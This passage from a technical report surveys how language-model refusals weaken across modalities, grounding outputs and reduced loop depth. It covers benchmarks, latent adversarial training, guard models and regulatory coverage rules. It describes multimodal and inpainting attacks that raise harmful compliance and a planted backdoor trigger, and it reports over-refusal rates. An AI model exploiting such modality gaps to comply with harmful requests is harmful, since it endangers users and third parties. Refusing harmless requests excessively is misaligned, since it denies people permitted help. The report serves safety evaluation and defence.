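The studies so far mostly add one modality at a time. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026, presented at ACM Multimedia) also tests combinations. It turns each of 972 harmful requests into 24 variants, for a total of 23,328 tests. Four variants use a single modality: text, image, video or audio. Eight pair text with one other modality, and 12 combine text and speech with an image or video. The pictures can show the harmful subject, present it as written words or do both, and some of the speech has added noise.

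A model that cannot make out a noisy recording may give a harmless reply for that reason alone. To avoid counting this as safety, Pan and colleagues first asked each model to describe what it saw or heard, and scored only the requests it had understood. Five language models judged the replies by majority vote, with people deciding the close cases. If C is the rate of harmful compliance among understood requests and R is the refusal rate, the safety score is

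(1 − C)(1 + 0.5R)/1.5.

A separate consistency score is e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the safety scores across the 24 variants. These are the results for six of the 11 models:

| Model | Harmful compliance, one modality | Text plus one other | Text, speech and pictures | Average safety score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
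| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 0.30 | 0.83 |

The safety score fell from 0.74 with single modalities to 0.32 with the full combination for MiniCPM-o 2.6, and from 0.89 to 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro. The drop for Gemini 3 Pro is probably too small. Putting its compliance rate of 27.5% and refusal rate of 63.5% into the formula gives 0.64, and averaging over variants cannot explain a difference that large. The compliance rates are a better guide, and they rose fourfold.

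Unified-IO 2 has the highest consistency score of all 11 models and the lowest safety score. It complied with around 60% of harmful requests regardless of input format. A model that always complied would have perfect consistency, so consistency scores are useful only alongside safety scores.

Most of the rise in harmful compliance that Pan and colleagues measured came from pairing text with one other modality, although they emphasize the danger of combining sound and pictures. Across all 11 models, harmful compliance averaged 16% with one modality, 31% with text and one other, and 37% with the full combination of text, sound and pictures. Seven of the 11 models were weakest against a full combination, but five or six would be expected by chance because half of the 24 variants are full combinations. A reviewer short of time should therefore test pairs first.

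Every request in the benchmark is harmful, so it can't distinguish a general drop in refusals from a loss of judgment. The early LLaVA tests had the same problem. A model may also understand different requests in different variants, so its scores for text and noisy speech can be based on different sets of requests. Comparing only the requests that the model understood in every variant would be fairer.

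### Training on one combination and testing on another

Pan and colleagues then tried to repair MiniCPM-o 2.6, using four existing safety datasets. Two contain only text, and two contain images and text. None contains audio. The table gives harmful compliance after training on each:

| Training data | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
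| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

To compare columns with different starting points, they calculated how much of the possible improvement in the safety score each dataset achieved:

(score after − score before)/(1 − score before).

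Every dataset achieved the largest share of the possible improvement on the combination of input types it was written for. HH-Harmless achieved 48% of the possible improvement on text but 25% on images with text. VLGuard achieved 69% on images with text, 57% on speech with text and 51% on all three together. Pan and colleagues call this a "diagonal effect" and see it as evidence that safety data generalize poorly to unfamiliar combinations.

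VLGuard contains images and text but no sound, yet it cut harmful compliance with spoken requests by two-thirds, from 49.8% to 16.9%. It also did as well on plain text as the better text-only dataset. Much of what a model learns about refusing with one added modality seems to carry over to another. The 20–25% harmful compliance that remains on the full combination is still far too high for requests that involve no jailbreak.

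Correcting a model's internal states, as Liu and colleagues did for images, looks less promising for speech. ShiftDC, a related method that compares those states with and without the added modality, lowered harmful compliance from 62.3% to 39.5% for images with text, but only from 49.8% to 45.4% for speech with text.

Pan and colleagues converted two safety datasets, HH-Harmless and VLGuard, into four versions each (text, image and text, speech and text, and all three) and trained a separate copy of the model on each version. Training on the version that matched the test worked only slightly better than training on the original data, and the improvement was smallest for the combination of all three. They conclude that harmful requests in complex combinations are inherently harder to handle, so the same number of examples achieves less.

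The result also complicates the case for wider coverage, because supplying the missing combinations should have helped a lot if their absence was the main reason for the failures. MiniCPM-o 2.6, an older and fairly weak model, may not have followed the combined inputs well enough to learn from them. Or each copy may have needed a mixture of versions to learn what the typed and spoken forms of a request have in common. Training one copy on all four versions together would test this second explanation. The experiment should include harmless requests in each form, since these results give no over-refusal rates.

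### Pointing and drawing

Lists of modalities usually cover a model's inputs, but a model can also learn new kinds of output. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, an October 2026 study, shows that refusal can carry over poorly to one of these, marking a location in an image. The study uses 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair have the same image and question, and they differ only in whether the model should answer in words or mark a location. In one pair, the question is which object to place on a conveyor belt so that it rolls off and injures someone.

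| Kind of harm | Refused when answering in words | Refused when marking a location |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social bias | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical danger from robots | 43.8% | 12.7% |

These are averages over five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all of them refused less often when marking a location than when answering in words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap on direct harm, refusing 93.6% of the time in words and 74.1% when pointing, but on physical danger its refusal rate fell from 86.0% in words to 39.6% when pointing. Software often acts on such coordinates directly, by clicking a button or moving a robot arm, so the answer may take effect before anyone reads it.

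Models might comply only because a request for coordinates leaves no room for a refusal. The researchers tested this by telling models they could refuse by returning a tiny placeholder box. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on requests involving robot dangers rose to 73.2%, but no other model exceeded 40% on any kind of harm. VisionReasoner-7B wrote reasoning in favor of refusing for 64.5% of the bias requests, but then marked a person in more than 99% of them.

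Training closed most of the gap. In the earlier experiments, refusals in question form did not carry over to grounding, but those experiments used only 20 of them, compared with 100 in grounding form. The full recipe for Qwen3-VL-8B combined both forms of refusal with ordinary grounding tasks and harmless requests. It raised refusal of harmful grounding requests from 9.7% to 96.5% for direct harm, and from 4.9% to 68.9% for robot dangers, which the training data did not include. Each version of the recipe needed at most 300 refusals. The model located objects as well as before, but its refusal of harmless requests on MOSSBench rose from 15.3% to 24.7%, which is less than half the rate after training on grounding refusals alone.

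*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) found that most open models that both understand and generate images gave safe results less than 70% of the time. Emu3 did so 38.75% of the time, while Qwen2.5-VL, which only understands images, reached 92.63%. Commercial models that do both scored much higher than the open ones, so the open models' low scores may come from less safety training rather than from combining the two abilities.

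### Running the checks

A reviewer can cover most of these failures by sending each request in six forms: typed alone, typed with a blank image, typed with an unrelated photograph, printed inside a picture, spoken, and spoken with a picture. A first screen with 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests in each form takes 360 tests. If adding a blank image changes the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in the same direction, the model's threshold for refusing has moved. If only the rate for harmful requests changes, the model may have become worse at telling the two apart, but a threshold shift can produce the same result when the rate for harmless requests is already close to 0% or 100% and can't change much.

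Some requests are harmful only because of what a scene shows or a voice reveals. These need their own tests, because converting typed requests into other formats will never produce them. Each test should include a written version that states the fact carried by the scene or voice, such as the speaker's age. If a model responds well to the written version but badly to the spoken one, it has learned the right response but isn't applying it to speech. The reviewer should also ask the model to describe what it saw or heard, so that a failure to understand isn't mistaken for a refusal.

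Testers should then run the same requests through every kind of output the service offers. Checking coordinates adds little work, since testers can easily tell a harmful box from a harmless one once the boxes are drawn on the image. Changing the encoder or encoder layer is a reason to test all six forms again.

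## Choosing a general remedy when a gap is found

Each repair described so far fits one design: layer-wise reinforcement learning for unusual image features, random-depth training and SafeBridge for loops, and expert repair for mixture-of-experts models. These repairs help with settings the developer has already found and can run during training. A developer may also want protection in settings nobody has listed, or for a type of input that has no safety data yet. More general options are to train on altered internal states, stop offering untested settings, or check the model's inputs and outputs with a separate guard model.

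### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well on them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the search inside the model. Let f be the layers up to some point and g the rest. For a request x with a desired reply y, an inner step looks for a limited change δ to the state f(x) that makes the model's error as large as possible. An outer step then adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the desired reply anyway:

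min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where ℓ is the error and ε limits the size of the change.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used this method (LAT) against failures for which they had no examples. They reasoned that a failure might be hard to trigger with an input but easy to trigger by changing the model's internal state directly. LAT usually balanced normal performance and robustness better than ordinary adversarial training, but its advantage ranged from 68% on some image tests to about 1% on text classification. In some configurations, it made a language model more responsive to a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted.

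Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the inner step a more specific aim, which is to find the change that makes a particular harmful reply most probable. The outer step trains the model to refuse despite that change. They altered the prompt's states at four layers of Llama-3-8B and combined this with a similar method that alters the token vectors before the first layer. Attacks in which another model rewrites the request succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after plain refusal training. The combined method used about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found the method hard to tune and tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

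The training still takes little compute in absolute terms for models of this size. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) gives a training time of 45 to 90 minutes with 150,000 harmless and 4,500 harmful examples, and proposes a variant that needs only 66 statements about personality traits. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical run of 500 training steps, with 16 search steps for each change and a size limit of 6.0.

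#### The cost in over-refusal

Sheshadri and colleagues reported almost no over-refusal. Their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of harmful ones. Later studies used harder tests and found much more over-refusal. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) found that LAT lowered the same model's compliance with XSTest's harmless requests from 66.0% to 44.4%. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that targeted LAT raised the model's refusal rate on OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, from 10.0% to 38.4%. The increase was much smaller in Mistral-7B, from 1.2% to 4.7%, so a developer can't use one model's results to predict how much over-refusal will rise in another.

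Chen and colleagues think LAT generalizes poorly because each search produces only one kind of harmful behaviour. Their method searches for 64 changes at once. It adds each change v_k at layer 10 and measures the average shift c_k it causes at layer 20 across several harmful requests. It then maximizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix C = [c_1, …, c_64]. This norm is large when the shifts are strong and different from one another.

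For Llama-3-8B, the new method kept OR-Bench refusals to 19.5%, about half the rate with targeted LAT. It also did better against an attack that disguises requests as code. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 100, the model's average score under this attack was 22.3 before training, 19.2 after targeted LAT and 8.3 after the new method. The 19.5% figure may somewhat understate over-refusal, because the training data included 1,000 other OR-Bench requests.

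#### Does it reach the states that a new design creates?

LAT trains on states that the safety data never produced, which seems to make it well suited to gaps in coverage, but it searches only near the states that the data did produce. Hu and colleagues tested this limit with an attack called inpainting, which gives a diffusion language model a harmful reply and has it fill in a prompt that would naturally lead to that reply. Inpainting broke Llama-3-8B on 94% of harmful tasks even after LAT. LAT had made the model robust to small changes around its training examples, but other ordinary wordings could still elicit harmful replies.

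Hu and colleagues then added 1,600 prompts written by the diffusion model to a related form of adversarial training. The share of tasks on which at least one of five attacks worked fell to 36%. Training on those prompts without the adversarial changes left it at 88%, so the model needed both. The quality of the prompts mattered too. At equal compliance with harmless requests, the 16 most effective prompts per task stopped 78% of inpainting attacks, while the 16 least effective stopped 39%. (The same technique generated the training prompts and the test attack, so the gain against other natural wordings may be smaller.)

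These experiments changed the wording of requests but not the model's depth, experts or input types. A developer can check whether LAT is likely to help with such a change by running the same harmful requests in the trained setting and the new one, then measuring

‖h_new(x) − h_trained(x)‖

at the layers where LAT made its changes. If most of these distances are larger than ε, LAT has not trained the model on states as far away as the new ones. If they are smaller, it may have helped, but the developer still has to test refusal.

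Raising ε to reach distant states can increase over-refusal and slightly reduce robustness, as Chen and colleagues found when they increased the size of their changes beyond the best value. Casper and colleagues also clipped every altered state to the range of values in the current batch, to keep the search realistic. For a new encoder or depth, clipping could exclude the states the developer wants to cover.

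Training directly in the new setting is therefore the better first step when a developer can run it. LAT makes more sense as an addition, to protect against variations the developer can't list.

### Synthetic stand-ins for images and sound

A developer who adds a new input type often has plenty of text safety data but none for the new type. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, get around this by creating the vectors that an encoder would produce, without creating an image or recording. They start with the encoder's output for a blank image or silent audio, freeze the whole model, and adjust only this output E to minimize

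L(E) = −½ Σ log Pr(y | x, P(E)),

where P is the projector and the sum covers two pairs of a question x and an answer y. One pair asks what the image shows, and its answer names a harmful activity. The other asks about the style. After enough steps, the model describes E as a picture of that activity, although no such picture exists. The developer then replaces the harmful words in a text request with "this activity", attaches E, and trains the model to refuse.

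Lu and colleagues write that a good embedding needs only two training samples and takes 24 seconds to produce on one consumer GPU. That is accurate, but the two samples are the question-and-answer pairs for a single embedding. The safety training used 3,000 text examples, 2,000 of them harmful. At 24 seconds each, 3,000 image embeddings take about 20 hours on one GPU, before the safety training starts. That is still far less work than collecting 3,000 suitable pictures.

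The table compares SEA with training on text alone and with training on images or speech from a generative model. Harmful compliance is the average over four kinds of test, and the last column measures speech understanding.

| Training | Harmful compliance, LLaVA-1.5 | Image understanding (MME) | Harmful compliance, Qwen2-Audio | Speech understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.7% | 1486 | 20.2% | 5.47 |
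| Text, supervised | 13.3% | 1157 | 11.9% | 5.58 |
| Generated media, supervised | 2.1% | 979 | 5.5% | 4.05 |
| SEA, supervised | 1.9% | 1114 | 2.3% | 4.87 |
| Text, DPO | 24.9% | 1433 | 16.4% | 5.58 |
| Generated media, DPO | 22.6% | 1420 | 3.3% | 5.64 |
| SEA, DPO | 10.0% | 1463 | 4.9% | 5.57 |

With supervised fine-tuning, SEA nearly eliminated harmful compliance but lowered LLaVA-1.5's MME score by a quarter. Using DPO instead preserved the score but left harmful compliance at 10.0%. For audio, DPO with generated speech was at least as good as SEA, probably because speech generators lose little of the original meaning. SEA is probably most useful for input types that have no good generator.

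The results for video are harder to interpret because the paper gives two different starting rates for Qwen2-VL-7B. The detailed breakdown supports an average of 34.5%, not the 52.7% in the table of training results. SEA with supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.3%, compared with 8.7% for text alone.

A rate that low could mean the model refuses almost any question about "this activity" in a video. Lu and colleagues measured general ability but not over-refusal, so a developer would have to test for this with harmless activities. SEA also can't create an embedding for something the model doesn't recognize. If the model later learns to recognize it, the developer will need to make new embeddings and train again.

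### Offering fewer settings

The simplest way to deal with an untested setting is not to offer it. A provider can fix the number of loops, turn off layer skipping or reject audio. This works for choices that the operator or user makes, but not for expert routing, because the router must choose experts for every token. It also works only while the provider controls the deployment, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model at another depth.

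A fixed depth removes the option of using less computation on easy requests. Rejecting an input type prevents users from doing anything they wanted it for, so a provider may prefer to convert the input to text and have the model respond to that. The model's internal states are then the ones that text safety training covered.

Lu and colleagues sent the same harmful requests to audio models in typed and spoken form, which provides a rough test of this idea for speech. Qwen-Audio complied with 12.2% of the typed requests and 47.2% of the spoken ones, so accurate transcription might remove about three-quarters of its compliance with spoken harmful requests. Qwen2-Audio complied with 14.7% of the typed requests and 7.7% of the spoken ones, so transcription could increase its harmful compliance. A provider should therefore compare the two forms before assuming that text is safer.

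Transcription discards the speaker's tone and age and any background sound, any of which can make an ordinary request unsafe to answer. It also makes the model less useful for music, pronunciation practice or identifying a noise. For pictures, a caption could help by putting a harmful scene into words, since the models in earlier tests refused typed requests much more reliably than requests whose harm was only in a picture. But the captioner may leave out the harmful detail, and the main model can't recover it. It also can't read a chart accurately or mark an object's location from a short description. Converting input to text suits a service that uses speech only as a replacement for typing, but it defeats the purpose of most image models.

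### Adding a guard model

A guard model is a separate classifier that reads the user's input, the main model's reply or both, and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. Its main advantage here is that cutting the main model's loops or changing its experts does not alter the guard. A guard that reads only written replies also doesn't have to handle new input types. However, it may miss a reply that is harmful only in context, such as coordinates for a robot arm or "yes, use the second one" in answer to a question about a picture.

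Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built guards that read text, images, video and audio. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on more than 210,000 labelled examples, each with an explanation, written by another model, of why the content was safe or unsafe. The guards learned to give a verdict, name the type of violation and explain their decision.

To test whether this knowledge transfers, Zhu and colleagues left one input type out of the training data at a time. They scored the guards by F1, which is

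2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of flagged items that are really unsafe and R is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags.

| Input type | F1 when included in training | F1 when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Image | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Average | 77.5 | 75.8 |

(The paper gives averages of 81.8 and 79.4, which leave out audio.)

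Leaving out an input type lowered scores by less than 2 points on average. The original Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored only 56.3 on images, so most of the improvement on images apparently came from training on other inputs. But the types overlap. Training on video exposes a guard to many images, and one of the two audio tests uses text requests read aloud by a speech program. The base model had also learned to understand all four types before Zhu and colleagues trained it, so the result may not extend to a type the base model has not learned.

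Guards also have coverage gaps. The 7-billion-parameter version of OMNIGUARD scored 87.8 on the requests read aloud but 43.7 on MuTox, a dataset of toxic speech. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed to moderate conversations about images, scored zero on all three image tests because it classified every image as safe. A provider that used it to screen uploaded pictures on their own would have had no protection. A reviewer should therefore list and test the guard's settings in the same way as the main model's.

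Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that writing explanations makes their guards slower than guards that give only a label. But training on explanations raised average F1 by 1 to 2 points for each input type compared with training on labels alone. A provider that needs quick replies might reasonably give up that gain.

### A worked example: halving the computation of a looped model

Suppose a provider runs Ouro-1.4B at four loops and wants to halve its computation. The figures in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* make it possible to compare most of the options. For the guard, assume that it catches a share r of the harmful requests and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the model's, then

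harmful compliance = p(1 − r), and harmless requests refused or blocked = q + (1 − q)f,

where p and q are the model's own rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal.

At two loops, p is 23.6%. The guard has to catch 67% of harmful requests to match the full-depth model's 7.9%, and 95% to match the 1.2% achieved by random-depth training.

A separate guard could use up the savings. Two loops of Ouro-1.4B use about 2.8 billion parameters per token, while the smaller version of OMNIGUARD uses about 3 billion for each token it reads or writes. A guard of that size makes more sense when the main model is much larger, or when the guard reads a short prompt and the main model writes a long reply.

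A probe on Ouro's internal state would take almost no extra compute. Azizi and colleagues trained one that, after one loop, scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one 96.0% of the time. If both sets of scores follow normal curves with equal spread, a probe that catches 67% of harmful requests would flag about 2% of harmless ones, and a probe that catches 95% would flag about 20%.

| Option | Computation | Harmful compliance | Harmless requests refused or blocked | Maths accuracy |
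|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four loops | 100% | 7.9% | 15.0% | 78.3% |
| Two loops, no remedy | 50% | 23.6% | 15.1% | 70.0% |
| Depth fixed at three loops | 75% | 11.7% | 12.0% | 71.7% |
| Two loops, random-depth training | 50% | 1.2% | 27.5% | 66.7% |
| Two loops, probe catching 67% (estimate) | Just over 50% | 7.9% | 17% | About 70% |
| Two loops, probe catching 95% (estimate) | Just over 50% | 1.2% | 32% | About 70% |

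Fixing the depth at three loops saves only a quarter of the computation, which falls short of the provider's target. It also leads to harmful compliance in about nine more replies out of 240, a difference that could be due to chance. Fixing the depth at two loops meets the target but roughly triples harmful compliance, so it needs another remedy alongside it.

Retraining is the only option with measured results that meets the target and makes the model safer, but it nearly doubles over-refusal. The probe looks better if matching the original model is enough. Its estimated results are probably optimistic, because the requests the model wrongly answers may also be the hardest for the probe to recognize. The provider should still try the probe first, since it requires only a few hundred labelled requests and no change to the weights. If the probe misses too many of the requests the two-loop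 model answers, the provider should retrain, with more harmless requests in the data to limit over-refusal. If neither works, the provider can use three loops and accept the smaller saving.

Whatever the provider chooses, it should compare the new version with the old one on the same harmful and harmless requests. Detecting a rise in over-refusal from 15% to 20% takes about 900 harmless requests, by the formula given earlier for comparing two rates. The 200 in Azizi and colleagues' test would miss many increases of that size. Each choice also has its own requirements:

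- *Retraining.* The retrained model must pass at every depth that the service can reach, including those used when traffic is heavy. It also has to withstand new attacks built against its new weights. If attacks remain a problem, the provider could test the method in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, but that method has its own over-refusal cost.
- *Fixing the depth.* The provider must show that no user request, automatic exit rule or fallback can select another depth. The chosen depth then has to meet the same limits on harmful compliance and over-refusal as the full model, and its accuracy has to be good enough for the service.
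- *Adding a guard.* The provider must test the guard and model together, counting a harmless request as refused if either one stops it. The tests should include attacks aimed at both and every input type that the service accepts. The provider should also measure the total computation, and make sure that a request doesn't go through unchecked when the guard fails or times out.

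## Deciding whether coverage belongs in an architecture review

Developers can voluntarily list a model's settings, test them and fix what fails. Regulators, and companies that write their own review procedures, must decide whether to require some of that work. EU rules already require developers to describe a model's architecture, but they don't clearly require tests at every depth. Aviation regulators set a stricter precedent by long expecting developers to measure how much of their software the tests exercise.

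### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document technical details such as architecture, parameters and input formats, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. Providers can use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has checkboxes for text, images, audio and video. Its recommended length is 20 words for the architecture and 100 for the main design specifications. Companies that build on the model receive the architecture description but not the design specifications. Authorities can get both, but only through a request that states its purpose.

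Twenty words can explain that a model is a mixture-of-experts transformer with variable depth, but not which depths a service uses or why. The form has no field for the settings that safety training included. The closest field is a general description of the training and test data, which may mention types of input. Providers also give a benchmark figure for the computation the model uses in operation, but a looped model has a different figure at each depth.

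Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have further obligations. They can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the Commission's page about the code, signing is optional and the chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers.

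Signatories give the EU's AI Office a high-level description of the model's architecture and explain how it differs from that of their other models. They keep a detailed description in case the office requests it. They must also summarize any novel architecture that materially advances capabilities or computational efficiency, which could include a design that saves computation by varying its depth.

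Signatories agree to test the modalities relevant to each systemic risk, match test conditions to expected use, and report how scores compare across versions and test settings. The preamble recognizes that the computing resources available during use can affect how well safeguards work. Read broadly, these commitments cover every depth that a service offers. But testers also have to bring out the model's full capabilities, and a model is usually most capable at full depth. A developer could therefore read the commitments as favouring the deepest setting, even though refusal may be weakest at a shallower one.

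#### Which changes trigger new tests

Signatories must update their report when they have reason to think that a change has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools and an "increase in inference compute". Reducing computation can also weaken refusal, as it did in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. The code's list is not exhaustive, and a change in the model's tendencies counts whatever its cause. But a provider that never tests the lower-compute setting may not notice the change. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version.

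A similar problem affects the exemptions for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. A model qualifies only if it has no known difference, in architecture or otherwise, that could foreseeably raise the risk. Because only known differences count, providers have a reason not to look for others, although they must leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

The code also has a narrower purpose than the tests in the preceding sections. Its four specified risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories have to consider other risks too, but a model that helps with petty fraud at one depth might not pose a systemic risk.

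### What developers publish

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 nor OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's architecture in its account of training. Readers can't tell from those accounts whether the models use experts or variable depth, or whether safety training reached every setting.

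Both companies also have frameworks that link testing and safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic evaluates models against thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards for Astra even inside the company, because the model could carry out cyberattacks. A new depth that weakened refusals without adding any capability would not cross such a threshold.

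The cards give more detail about how each company ran its tests. Fable and Mythos have identical weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic states which one each section evaluates. It tested resistance to malicious instructions separately for coding, computer use and web browsing. It also found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) includes safety instructions. A business that writes its own system prompt can't assume the same result.

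OpenAI reports a separate set of harmful requests that combine text and images. It ran its main safety tests without the additional safeguards used in deployment, so the model itself had to meet the standard, but it kept the age-specific protections on for users under 18. These choices are useful for a reviewer to copy because they show both what the model does alone and what a particular group of users will encounter.

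Even a careful developer can test the wrong configuration. Nineteen days after releasing Astra's card, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench scores because the original evaluation had been misconfigured. HealthBench measures the quality of health answers, not refusal, but a safety test could be misconfigured in the same way.

Models with a fixed architecture can also have several settings. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 accepts text and images and offers five reasoning levels. That makes ten combinations of level and input type. Reasoning levels usually control how much a model writes before answering, not how many layers process each token. A reviewer should still list them, because a model that refuses a request at one level may not refuse it at another.

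### How aviation uses coverage

Aviation software developers usually seek approval under a standard called DO-178. They first assign the software a level based on how dangerous a failure would be, with A the most critical. Hayhurst (2001), in a tutorial on the earlier version, DO-178B, sets out three coverage requirements. Chen lists the same three for the current version, DO-178C.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Software levels |
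|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement in the program | A, B and C |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out each possible way | A and B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can change the decision by itself | A |

Suppose an alarm sounds if A is true and either B or C is true. A test that sounds the alarm runs the relevant statements, and adding a test that leaves it silent achieves decision coverage. MC/DC takes four of the eight possible combinations. The alarm sounds when A and B are true and C is false. Changing only A or only B to false silences it. If A stays true and B stays false, changing C to true sounds it again. Together, these four tests show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. A decision with ten conditions typically needs at least 11 tests for MC/DC, compared with 1,024 to cover every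 combination.

Engineers write tests from the software's requirements, run them, and only then measure coverage to find the code the tests missed. A gap can mean a missing test, an unwritten requirement, or program behavior that nobody intended. According to the FAA, the analysis is meant to check that the tests are complete and help show that the software has no unintended functions.

Hayhurst's tutorial stresses that coverage is "a measure, not a method or a test". It acknowledges that the industry relies on coverage partly because nobody has found an objective test measure of software quality. NASA requires 100% modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for its safety-critical software.

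Requiring 100% coverage makes sense for code because engineers can list every condition, inspect the ones the tests missed and remove code that has no purpose. They can't inspect an unexercised neuron in the same way, and activating it once would reveal little about how it behaves with other inputs. The part of the aviation method that transfers best is its order, in which engineers define what the system should do, test that, and then use coverage to find what the tests missed.

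#### Guidance for machine learning

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has published guidance that adapts this approach to machine learning. An applicant first defines the conditions in which the model will operate, such as the range of weather, brightness and camera blur. The training, validation and test data must all be complete and representative for that domain. The applicant must then verify that the model's output is stable throughout the domain, including at its edges, and test the model on inputs from outside it.

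One way to check completeness is to divide each condition into ranges and count the examples in every combination. Ten conditions with five ranges each give about 9.8 million combinations, so many will probably be empty. In its guidance, EASA sets no required score for completeness and advises applicants to use several methods and expert judgement, case by case. Werner (2025) points out in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* that developers also have no prescribed format or method for defining the domain.

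Nobody can precisely define the operating domain of a general-purpose chatbot, because people can ask it about anything. But the developer can list the depths and input types the chatbot offers. A review can therefore require tests of every depth and input type, even though those tests can't cover every possible request.

The guidance also covers changes made after training. Applicants must assess the effects of pruning (removing parts of the model) and quantization (storing its weights with less precision). They must also use the test data to evaluate the version that will run in operation, and investigate differences between the hardware used in training and in operation. Cutting a looped model from four passes to two is a similar change, because it saves computation and can alter behaviour without changing the weights.

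There is still little experience of applying such rules. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, applying them to particular areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. ED-324, an industry standard for certifying aircraft products that use AI, was still under development when EUROCAE (2026), the European body that writes such standards, published its annual report in June.

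### The case for a requirement

The main argument for including coverage in an architecture review is that developers may test a model at one setting and serve it at another. The loss of refusals in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at two loops shows why developers should test a lower-compute setting for safety as well as usefulness. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's principle of safety-capability parity also supports this.

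The clearest failures come from small open models with limited safety training, so a leading developer's model might refuse just as reliably in every setting. The good transfer of refusal between languages makes this plausible. But a developer can check with a few dozen requests per setting, so uncertainty about frontier models is a reason to run the tests.

Supporters can also argue that coverage gaps take less effort to close before training ends. The experiments only partly support this. Random-depth training and the repair for grounding both improved released models with fairly few examples of refusals, so late repairs can take little effort.

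Retesting a repaired model takes more work than the repair itself, because new weights need new tests in every setting, including new attacks. Under the European Commission's code, evaluators should normally have at least 20 business days for most kinds of evaluation. A provider also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A developer should therefore list the settings before the final round of safety training, when one set of tests can cover all the repairs.

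A requirement to test before release would also change developers' incentives. If providers have to act only on known problems, the provider that tests least has the fewest obligations. Providers already have to monitor their models after release and report serious incidents. This monitoring may reveal a setting where safety training is weak, but only after people have used it, whereas testing before release could prevent harm from such a setting.

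### The case against a requirement

No coverage measure is known to predict where a language model will fail to refuse, and neuron coverage did poorly in tests by Harel-Canada, Ren and their colleagues. Aviation adopted its coverage measures without a proven link to software quality, but it has a clear reason to investigate code that no test has run. The evidence for neural networks gives regulators no comparable reason to require a particular coverage score.

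A coverage score is also easy to game. A developer could raise expert coverage with a few stray tokens, or meet a feature target by writing examples for the missing features, the method used in *Qwen-Scope*. Such examples can improve a dataset, but a developer could also write them only to reach the required score.

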